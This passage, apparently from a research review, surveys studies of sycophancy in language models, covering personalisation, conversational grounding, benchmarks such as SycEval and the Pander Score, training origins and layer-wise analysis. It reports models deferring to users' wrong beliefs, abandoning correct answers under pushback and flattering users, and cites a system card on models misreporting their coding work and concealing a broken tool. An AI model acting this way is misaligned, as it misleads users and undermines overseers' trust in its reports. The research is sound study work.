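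Having the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had described a student's politics "very accurately", its explanations scored higher than when it had declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Claude described politics at least somewhat accurately for 45% of the students, and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%.

Students rated how close the policy in an explanation was to their own politics, so these ratings measure closeness of judgment more than shared organisation. A student who thinks about healthcare mainly in terms of personal freedom could rate an explanation as "very similar" even if its reasoning was entirely about cost. The same students rated both the model's guess and its explanations, so some of the link between the two ratings could come from students who rated both generously. The researchers did not test memory profiles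 on the political questions, so it is unclear whether the profiles that increased agreement so much would also have increased mirroring.

### Personal details without personal opinions

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested more models but used invented users. They distinguish two kinds of alignment that personal information might change. *Affective alignment* concerns tone, such as whether a reply validates the user's emotions, and *epistemic alignment* concerns belief, such as whether the model accepts the user's framing of a problem or abandons its own position.

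GPT-4o wrote 500 user descriptions from random combinations of traits, including age, education, employment and personality. Nine models then answered questions with and without a randomly chosen description. GPT-4o mini compared the two replies and decided which showed more of a given quality. If personal details made no difference, GPT-4o mini would choose the personalised reply 50% of the time.

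| Quality | Personalised reply showed more of it: personal advice | Personalised reply showed more of it: moral disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging or deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The personalised replies were generally warmer and more hesitant, but when giving personal advice they were much more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information makes models more independent when they act as advisers.

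The researchers attached descriptions to questions at random, so the traits had nothing to do with the person who had originally asked. A model that told someone their trouble at work came from being introverted would be challenging their framing, but on the basis of a randomly assigned trait. The result shows that models use personal details to reinterpret problems, but it doesn't show that the new interpretations are right.

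Kelley and Riedl took their moral disputes from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, but found that personal details did not change how much responsibility the models assigned to the user. The difference may come from the instructions. Jain and colleagues' memory profiles came with a prompt to personalise, whereas Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models what to do with the descriptions. The studies also used mostly different models and measured blame differently. One judged which of two replies blamed the user more, and the other counted replies that assigned no blame.

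Personal details made models more accommodating in debates. A model argued for a position, such as that biofuel is a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions, and the user replied only "I strongly disagree with your argument." The personalised response was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of comparisons. The user gave no reasons, and the personal details contained no opinions about biofuel, so this openness can't have come from evidence or from learning how the user thinks about energy.

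In a follow-up with one model, Qwen3 235B, demographic details alone made the response to disagreement more open in 83.5% of comparisons, almost as often as a full first-person description (84.5%). Adding neutral text instead of a description had no effect. On this test, demographic details alone produced nearly the whole effect, although the paper's abstract says that demographic information alone does not drive the effects.

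Kelley and Riedl also had two copies of Qwen3 235B debate for ten rounds, one defending a position and the other attacking it. The defender became more likely to switch sides as the debate went on. Knowing personal details about its opponent did not significantly change how often it switched, but it switched significantly more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. Switching in response to such arguments is harder to classify as sycophancy, because a relevant experience can be a reason to reconsider. The same kind of argument made the model more likely to abandon a user's long-term goal in favour of what the user wanted at the time.

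### When mirroring a viewpoint counts as understanding

Jain and colleagues measured how much models mirrored the students on political questions, but they acknowledge that how much mirroring is excessive is a value judgment. The students had asked for neither a policy they would like nor a balanced survey. On almost any of these subjects, a model could choose among many reasonable policies, and choosing one that suits the user is not a factual error. The researchers worry that, over time, users who get only explanations that suit their views may become more entrenched in them.

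They suggest that some mirroring may help in personal advice but be inappropriate in political discussion. Whether mirroring is appropriate probably depends more on what the user is asking than on the subject. If Ines wants help explaining her view of gun control to her brother, a good reply has to use her reasons. But if she asks what the arguments about gun control are, a reply that gives only her reasons doesn't answer the question.

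Understanding Ines also requires more than knowing which side she is on. A model that has guessed she is liberal can suggest stricter background checks, and she will probably approve, even if the model doesn't know that her support for gun control comes from a shooting in her town. A model that did know could predict that she would care much less about a gun restriction that would not have prevented that shooting. Like flat D, such a restriction would distinguish the two models.

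A model could use the same knowledge to disagree with Ines. It might explain the case for armed guards in schools, a policy she opposes, by discussing what guards could and could not have done on the day of the shooting. This reply would draw on far more of her representation than the suggestion about background checks. But on the scale the students used, she would probably have given the suggestion a 4 and the explanation a 1.

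## Conversation records: whether models check that they have understood

A model that doesn't know why Ines supports gun control can ask her. In psychology, *grounding* is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood one another. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who described grounding as seeking and giving evidence of what both parties take to be common ground. People do as much of this as their purpose requires. An air traffic controller must be certain that a pilot has understood, while someone chatting in a checkout queue can let a misunderstanding pass.

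### How two people settle on a term

Suppose Hana and Karim have pictures of the same baskets, and Hana has to tell Karim which one to pick. She says "the round one with the lid". Karim asks, "The one like a beehive?" and Hana says yes. The next time that basket comes up, she says "the beehive" and he answers "got it". Karim's question is a request for *clarification*, and "got it" is an *acknowledgement*. If he had picked the wrong basket and Hana had said "no, the taller one", that would have been a *repair*.

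"The beehive" is now what Brennan and Clark called a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between two partners to see an object in a certain way. One real pair in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues tried several descriptions of a basket over two rounds before settling on "scary rodent". The partner choosing the baskets supplied some of the words. Another pair might call the same basket something else.

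A pact is good evidence that both partners see the basket the same way, but not proof. Hana may think of a beehive because of the shape and Karim because of the woven straw. They would discover the difference only if they came across a flat straw basket and Karim called that a beehive too.

### The same word for different concepts

People can differ in this way even about ordinary words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and judgments about features for words in two domains. They grouped people who answered alike, then estimated how many variants of each concept exist in the population, using a method from ecology for estimating the number of species in an area. Even common nouns had at least 10 to 30 measurably different variants. According to Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple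 Concept*, participants disagreed about whether seals are graceful, for example, and their concepts of politicians such as Joe Biden varied even more than their concepts of animals.

The participants also tended to believe, wrongly, that other people shared their meanings, and someone who believes that has little reason to check.

These differences can interfere with communication. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, asked people questions such as whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a dolphin. Some people gave more weight to kinship than others did, as Karim does, and they showed the same tendency when comparing man-made objects. Pairs with different tendencies did worse when one partner had to identify items from the other's descriptions.

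### How often models check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared what models and people said at the same points in conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own. In one lesson, a student explained that being leader of the class was "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and said it was a big responsibility.

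GPT-4 then counted the messages that contained one of three acts. Two of these were follow-ups, which ask for more about something the speaker has understood, and clarifications, which check what the other person meant.

| Act | Conversations | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Follow-up | English lessons | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Follow-up | Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% |
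| Acknowledgement | Emotional support | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Acknowledgement | English lessons | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Acknowledgement | Persuasion | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Clarification | Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% |
| Clarification | English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Clarification | Persuasion | 0.3% | 0% |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain such an act. Even in the English lessons, where GPT-3.5 asked about as many follow-up questions as the teachers, it seldom asked them at the same points.

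Preference training seems to be partly responsible. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, supervised fine-tuning did not change how closely its use of these acts matched people's, but preference optimisation made the match steadily worse. In the preference data, 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. Such training can reward a model for not finding out how the user sees a problem, as well as for agreeing with the user. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be related to this tendency to presume common ground.

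Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions brought the timing of its follow-up questions only slightly closer to people's. With this instruction, it asked them in 42.3% of its emotional-support messages, far more often than people did.

### Trouble in real chats

A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined people's own conversations with models. It analysed about 55,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's models that users agreed to share, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, it used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o mini labelled the acts in each message.

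In the chats with models, about 23% of users' messages corrected a misunderstanding or rephrased a request after a failure, compared with about 7% when the assistant was a person. Models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their replies, while human assistants did so in 5%.

The study's best-known finding, that models were a third as likely as humans to ask for clarification, compares the models with the users in the same chats. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages and models in 2%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also did so in only 2%, so the assistant's role may explain the difference. The role explains the difference in follow-ups less well, because users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The researchers caution that the tasks in the three collections differ, which makes direct comparison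 difficult.

A long answer can also replace a question. If it's unclear whether a user wants a quiet flat or a cheap one, a model can rank flats both ways and let the user choose. That may work well enough, but the model then gets no information about what the user cares about unless the user mentions it.

Users who have just signalled a misunderstanding are more likely to signal one in their next turn than users starting a conversation. On WildChat, the probability that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 if the user's previous turn had signalled one. On Bing Chat, the probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32. This doesn't establish that the first misunderstanding caused the second, since a very vague request, or one that the model cannot carry out, could produce both.

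The researchers also built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 WildChat requests. They trained a program to predict, from the request alone, whether the user would later have to correct the model, clarify something or follow up. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 asked a suitable question in only 2.2% of the cases that called for one. However, the program predicted how users would continue only modestly better than chance, and some of the requests it selected, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", could reasonably get a direct answer. When the researchers told a small Llama model to ask a question whenever the program predicted trouble, it scored 54% overall, compared with an average of 23% for the seven models without this help.

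The models in these chats are now old. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models still recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is That Clear?* that commercial assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, so the rates from these chats may not apply to them.

A model that asks questions may still misunderstand the user. Zheng and colleagues wrote answers that followed a preference the user had just given in reply to the assistant's question but broke a requirement the user had stated at the start. Users felt better understood when the assistant had asked questions, whether or not the answer met their requirements.

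### Misunderstandings that leave no trace

Suppose a user ranks flats by how quiet they are, a model ranks them by how cheap they are, and both favour flat A. If the model recommends flat A and the user thanks it, the user has no reason to notice that they ranked the flats differently. The log contains a request, an answer and an acknowledgement, so a researcher would count the conversation as a success.

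Misunderstandings can also be hard to see in logs even when the user noticed them. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour. A researcher who read only the earlier session might think the user had got what they wanted and left. In the basket experiment, some people at first asked their AI partner clarifying questions but stopped when the answers didn't help. Their later messages contain fewer signs of trouble, even though understanding had not improved.

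A missing question doesn't prove that the model misunderstood. If the model has guessed correctly what the user wants, asking would only waste time. A conversation with several repairs may also leave two people with more common ground than a conversation with none, because they have found out where they differed.

A researcher can detect misunderstandings more easily when they know which object the speaker has in mind. If Karim says "got it" and picks the wrong basket, the researcher can see the mistake even if neither Karim nor Hana notices it.

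### Whether models form pacts

In a *repeated reference game*, one partner describes the same objects over several rounds and the other identifies them. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) used such games to test models that process both images and text. The models could often follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but they did not shorten their own unless told to.

Zeng and colleagues had 89 pairs match 12 baskets in each of four rounds. Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% while using fewer words each round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 models fell from 92% to 77% and kept using many words. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by roughly 15 points a round. The model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order and kept introducing new words for baskets the person had already identified.

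*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) tested pairs using abstract figures called tangrams. Pairs of GPT-5 models improved, as did pairs of people. Only pairs of a person and a model did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the model to describe things as a person would.

Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these results in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. They used the basket task again but gave the models the images from earlier rounds, which the first basket experiment had not done. Pairs of models were now highly accurate, so the earlier decline may have had more to do with memory than with pacts. GPT-5.5 pairs told to be informative but concise still used about 710 words a round, while those told explicitly to shorten and reuse their descriptions used 76% fewer. By the last round, these pairs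 described all 12 baskets in 33 words, using labels such as "tall cylinder", and were 97.5% accurate.

The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the instruction to shorten may not account for the whole change. These short labels are weaker evidence of a pact than Hana's "beehive". Hana shortened her description because Karim had shown he understood it, whereas the models were following an instruction. Shortening too early could confuse a partner who saw the baskets differently.

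Partners can also use the same words without having picked them up from each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and recordings of 42 human pairs, all describing tangrams. They made artificial pairs by combining one pair's round with another pair's round about the same shape. The two halves came from separate conversations, so any pact between real partners about what to call the shape should have been absent from the artificial pairs.

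Among people, about one turn in five contained a label that both partners used, and such turns were rare in the artificial pairs. Among the GPT-5 agents, about 98% of turns contained a shared label in both real and artificial pairs, partly because their turns were about eight times as long as people's. Where a person might say "the batman", GPT-5 produced descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The agents' sessions were also shorter, which gave them fewer chances to settle on a label.

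Two copies of GPT-5 presumably represent the shapes in the same way before they start talking, so they can share a representation and vocabulary without having established any common ground. A user and a model don't start with that shared representation, which may be why mixed pairs do worst.

Models can learn to adapt to a human partner. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes training that rewarded a model for getting its meaning across and for keeping messages short. In games where the model described photographs to human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter over the course of a game while success rose by 16%. Because the listeners did not share the model's training, this is better evidence that people understood the short descriptions than a game between two copies of the model would be.

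Without such training, the person may be the one who adapts. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, which had trouble keeping track of the puzzle, so the same kinds of repair kept recurring. Zeng and colleagues report that people still adopted the model's names for the pieces more often than the model adopted theirs. If a user and a model end up using the same terms, the user may have adopted the model's way of describing the problem.

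## Behavioural tests for sycophantic agreement

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the user's opinion by changing the opinion and keeping the question the same. They do this in several ways, and they also test whether a model will question an assumption built into a request.

### Five tests on three models

Suppose three models give advice about the four flats. One ranks them by quietness, as the user does, and one ranks them by cheapness. The third is the agent that repeats whatever ranking the user has stated. Flat A is both quieter and cheaper than flat C, so a user who claims that C is better is wrong by either standard.

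| Test | What the user does | Model that ranks by quietness | Model that ranks by cheapness | Model that repeats the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a wrong belief | Claims that C is better than A and asks what the model thinks | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Challenging a correct answer | Objects that C is better after the model has put A first | Keeps A first | Keeps A first | Switches to C |
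| Taking opposite positions | Prefers A to C in one conversation and C to A in another | Prefers A both times | Prefers A both times | Agrees both times |
| Withholding the user's view | Asks for a ranking of A, B and C without giving one | A, B, C | A, B, C | Has nothing to repeat |
| Framing the question | Asks how to apply for D, since it is quieter than B | Explains how | Points out that D costs far more | Explains how |

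The first four tests identify the model that repeats the user, but the other two models respond identically to each other, so a model that passes may share the user's representation or agree by coincidence. The framing test distinguishes those two, but it can't distinguish the model that shares the user's representation from the one that repeats the user, because neither mentions the rent.

If the researcher adds flat D to the ranking, the model that ranks the cheapest flats highest no longer matches the user. But a model that ranked flats by size would still match if the larger flats happened to be the quieter ones. A researcher therefore has to withhold the user's view to rule out repetition, and also choose items on which the user's representation and the most likely alternatives lead to different answers.

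A model may be able to infer an opinion that the user has left out of the question. In the two-week study of 38 students, models could sometimes infer a student's politics from past conversations.

### How the published tests differ from the ideal

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three published benchmarks, one of which is SycEval. In SycEval, a model answers a question about mathematics or medicine and the user then objects. The objections escalate from plain disagreement to an appeal to authority, a justification and finally a citation. A change from a right answer to a wrong one counts as *regressive* sycophancy, and a change from wrong to right counts as *progressive*. Only the regressive kind is clearly a mistake. But when the user offers a justification or a citation, a model that gives way may be misjudging what looks like evidence, not simply deferring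 to the user.

In the second benchmark, by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user. A model whose opinions don't depend on the user should score about 50% if the users' views are evenly balanced.

The third, ELEPHANT, includes 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts. In each pair, one post is by a writer the forum judged not at fault, and the other retells the same dispute from the other party's side. A model counts as sycophantic if it says that neither writer is in the wrong. It can answer only that the writer is or isn't in the wrong, so it would also fail if it judged that neither party had behaved badly. ELEPHANT tests framing with 3,777 statements that contain assumptions, and a second language model judges whether each reply accepts or challenges the assumption.

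*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) lists weaknesses of common test designs. Prompts that describe an invented user may confound sycophancy with personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't distinguish a model that lacks confidence from one that defers to the user, since either might change its answer.

### The Pander Score

A model can shift its stated judgment towards a user's without switching sides. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of an employee whose boss is convinced that a deal will close. The employee is nearly certain that it won't, but tells the boss that there is still hope. A test that only counted changes of side would not detect this shift.

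To measure such partial movement, they took 349 factual claims, such as that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression by more than a stated amount. Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 32 prompts about each claim, some implying that the user believed it and others that the user doubted it. The same two models then estimated how probable each prompt and each reply made the claim sound, by judging how much someone who had written it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true.

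For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

Here v is the probability that the user seems to assign to the claim, and c is the probability that the reply expresses for it. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a move from 0.95 to 0.99 is about eight times as large as one from 0.50 to 0.55. The slope β measures how much c changes with v on this scale, and the Pander Score is 100 times the average slope across all claims.

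Suppose a model's replies would otherwise give a claim a 50% probability, and one user seems 90% sure that the claim is true while another seems only 10% sure. With a score of 0, the model's replies to both users give a probability of 50%. With a score of 28, they give about 65% to the first user and 35% to the second. With a score of 70, the figures are 82% and 18%. A model that repeated each user's confidence would score 100.

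The intercept α captures the model's own leaning on the claim, so a model isn't penalised for agreeing with a user when it would have given the same answer anyway. However, the score therefore doesn't measure that leaning. On the claim that D is a better flat than B, the model that ranks by quietness and the model that ranks by cheapness would have very different intercepts but the same slope of zero.

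Botas and colleagues gave over 11,000 prompts to 18 models. Before calculating the scores, they discarded any prompt that seemed to give the model new evidence. They scored ordinary questions separately from instructions, in which the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. These are the results for six leading models as of August 2026:

| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instruction |
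|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models scored higher under instruction. Following an instruction is often harmless, as when someone preparing for a debate asks for arguments in favour of school uniforms, so the researchers kept only instructions where it mattered whether the claim was true. In their example, a doctor asserts that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. A model can do such a task and still flag the assumption. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 reproduced the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

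The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. It stayed much the same when the researchers changed the judges or the set of claims. But in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on prompts written by Gemini 3 Flash, and most of the scores in the table are smaller than that difference. The judges' estimates correlated fairly well with people's (0.77 for replies and 0.83 for prompts).

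A model can also score low for bad reasons. One that never changed its mind would score 0 even if it ignored good evidence, and a model given instructions could lower its score by refusing more tasks. The test also covers only single exchanges in English. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. These conversations came from ordinary use, so those with pushback may have differed in other ways.

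### What developers report about current models

Developers also publish test results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" replies. Anthropic also rates Sonnet 5 as less well aligned overall than its more capable recent models.

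Sonnet 4.6 scored 12 under instruction in the Pander Score study, the lowest of all 18 models. A developer can therefore find a marked improvement over a model that already ranks among the least deferential in an outside test. The two tests may well measure different behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains in a related kind of honesty, which is whether a model is truthful about what it has done. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to disclose it about ten times as often. A model could pass both tests and still agree with a user's mistaken judgment.

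On this evidence, the best current models hardly change their answers to match a user's opinion on a factual question, at least in a single exchange. They are much less reliable when the opinion is embedded in a task. The high rates of sycophancy in models from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how current models behave in either case.

### Where helpfulness becomes sycophancy

None of these scores shows how much accommodation is too much. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), Li, Barry and colleagues describe sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between *social alignment* (politeness, empathy and support) and *epistemic integrity* (staying grounded in evidence and correcting the user where necessary).

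They propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering view of themselves. The reply must move towards that cue or align with it. This must make the reply a worse guide to the truth, for example by leaving a false premise unexamined or omitting a relevant alternative. A warm reply to someone upset about losing a flat meets the first two conditions at most. A model that revises its view of D after hearing about the trains has moved towards the user but has not become a worse guide to the truth.

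The account distinguishes four mechanisms by which a reply can cross the boundary:

| Mechanism | Example with the flats | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit answer alignment | The model agrees that C is better than A | Stating a wrong belief |
| Premise endorsement | The user assumes that cheap flats are always noisy, and the model builds on this although A is both cheap and quiet | Framing the question |
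| Affective over-alignment | The model praises the user's eye for property so warmly that the user stops checking | None of the five |
| Stance instability | The model puts A first, then gives way when the user objects | Challenging a correct answer |

The researchers also grade severity, from a slight softening of the truth to distortions with serious consequences. They have tried the scheme on only 48 items so far, enough to suggest that annotators can use it but too few to suggest that they would agree across a wide range of conversations.

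The three conditions give a different result from a purely causal definition, under which a model is sycophantic only if the user's stated belief changed its answer. The model that ranks flats by quietness and never mentions rent would have done so whatever the user said, so it is not sycophantic by the causal definition. It might be sycophantic by the three conditions, because the user has expressed a preference, the reply aligns with it, and the reply omits something relevant. The causal definition is better suited to finding out why a model agreed, and the three conditions to deciding whether the agreement did the user any good.

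*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts sycophancy with empathy. Empathy includes understanding how a situation looks to the other person, whereas sycophancy can imitate the result by echoing what the person feels or thinks. The paper distinguishes informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's factual claims, judgments or emotions, respectively. The contrast with empathy is useful, but it depends on what the model has understood, which readers cannot observe directly from its reply.

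### What experts count as sycophancy

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered models openly accepting a user's mistake about something verifiable. Only 16 covered subtler ways of favouring a user's opinion, such as presenting evidence selectively or leaving out alternatives. Just one looked at how a model might quietly lower its standards or defer to a user's supposed ability.

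In a survey of 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The researchers also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Differences between the behaviours explained only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between the researchers and from inconsistency. The average ratings were still very stable, so the field as a whole ranks the behaviours in a rough order, although few individual researchers share that ranking.

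Abandoning a correct answer under pressure had the highest average. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Reflecting a user's interpretation of a subjective matter without presenting other views averaged 1.11. A model that shared the user's representation might do this without deferring to the user, because it would not represent the other views as relevant.

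According to Ye and colleagues, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. These rankings could both be right, because SycEval measures whether a model gives way on facts, while ELEPHANT mostly measures how it handles personal advice. A developer's claim that a new model is less sycophantic therefore means little unless the developer names the test.

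### The missing user

Batzner and colleagues object that sycophancy means trying to win a person's approval, but none of the evaluations they reviewed measured how people perceive the replies. They recommend using more modest terms, such as "agreeableness bias", until researchers measure those perceptions.

For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of those that seemed obsequious, and they had mixed views of uncritical agreement. The more sycophantic a chatbot seemed, the more empathetic it also seemed.

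The raters were reading other users' conversations, so their ratings don't show how the users themselves saw the replies. They also rated uncritical agreement only by whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points or questioned the user's assumptions. A model that independently reached the user's view and organised the problem in the same way would get the same ratings as one that repeated the user's view.

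The objection is strongest where sycophancy is a matter of tone, since people are the obvious judges of whether praise is excessive. It is weaker for factual questions. If a model tells one user that A is better than C and another that C is better than A, it has deferred to at least one of them, even if neither user noticed.

In these tests, researchers give the model a verdict, often from an invented person, and record how it responds. They don't ask how anyone reached the verdict, so they have no measurement of the user's representation to compare with the model's.

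### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in the assistants of the time. They also found that people, and the preference models trained to predict people's choices, often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference learning is the primary cause.

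Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training. They used three small models whose developers have released intermediate versions: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The table gives each version's percentage score on the three benchmarks. The ELEPHANT figures here combine emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of framing.

| Benchmark | Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
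|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (giving up a correct answer) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (siding with the user's opinion) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (social sycophancy) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
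| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning designed for tasks with checkable answers.

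Acceptance of a user's framing was already common before fine-tuning and changed little afterwards in most of the models. Before fine-tuning, a model has been trained only to predict text, not to please anyone. It probably accepts the framing because most texts continue in the terms they began with.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data, using the activations that go with siding with a user. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the data does reward sycophancy, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding about what people prefer. But the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning scored about as high as the preference data for two of the models, and the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many of them. The study therefore challenges the claim that preference training is the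 main source of sycophancy, at least for these models.

It is unclear whether the same holds for the systems most people use. The models studied are far smaller, and their preference stage trained them directly on pairs of answers, without a separate preference model to score new ones. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears in supervised fine-tuning could therefore come from the larger models' preference training, passed on through the example answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence because the developers of the larger models do not publish their training recipes.

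## What happens inside a model when it agrees

Suppose a model ranks flat A above flat C, the user objects that C is better, and the model agrees. The model may now represent C as the better flat, or it may still represent A as quieter and cheaper and have changed only its answer. The reply could be identical in both cases, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations.

Studies of what happens inside a model when it agrees with a user mostly use open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because the developers of the leading systems keep their parameters private. The best current models seldom change a factual answer to suit a user's opinion in a single exchange, so they may work differently from these smaller models.

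### Following an answer through the layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models with about 7 billion parameters each multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They asked each question once on its own and once with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong answer. On average, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%.

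Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, since a model guessing at random would choose the user's answer a quarter of the time. The 63.7% figure is therefore an overestimate of sycophancy under Hassani and colleagues' causal definition.

To find out when a model settles on the user's answer, Wang and colleagues used a technique called the *logit lens*. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into scores for possible next words. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. The researchers turned the scores for the four options into a *decision score*:

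DS(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If options A, B, C and D score 4, 3, 1 and 0 at some layer, the decision score is 1 for A and 0.75 for B. Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 would give the same decision scores, so the measure shows which option is ahead but not the size of its lead in the raw scores.

In the first ten of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out. Runs with and without the user's opinion separated between layers 16 and 19. The correct answer moved ahead unless the user had given an opinion, in which case the user's answer moved ahead and its influence became dominant at about layer 19. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same shift came at about layer 22.

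When the user gave an opinion, Llama never developed a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer, though it could answer many of the same questions correctly when nobody offered an opinion. The opinion therefore seems to have stopped that preference from forming, rather than replacing a right answer the model had already reached, as "overridden" suggests. However, the logit lens could have missed knowledge in the activations, because it detects only what the model's final step can already turn into an answer.

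Wang and colleagues then asked whether the opinion also changes the model's representation more deeply. At each layer, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions without the opinion (P) and with it (Q):

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))
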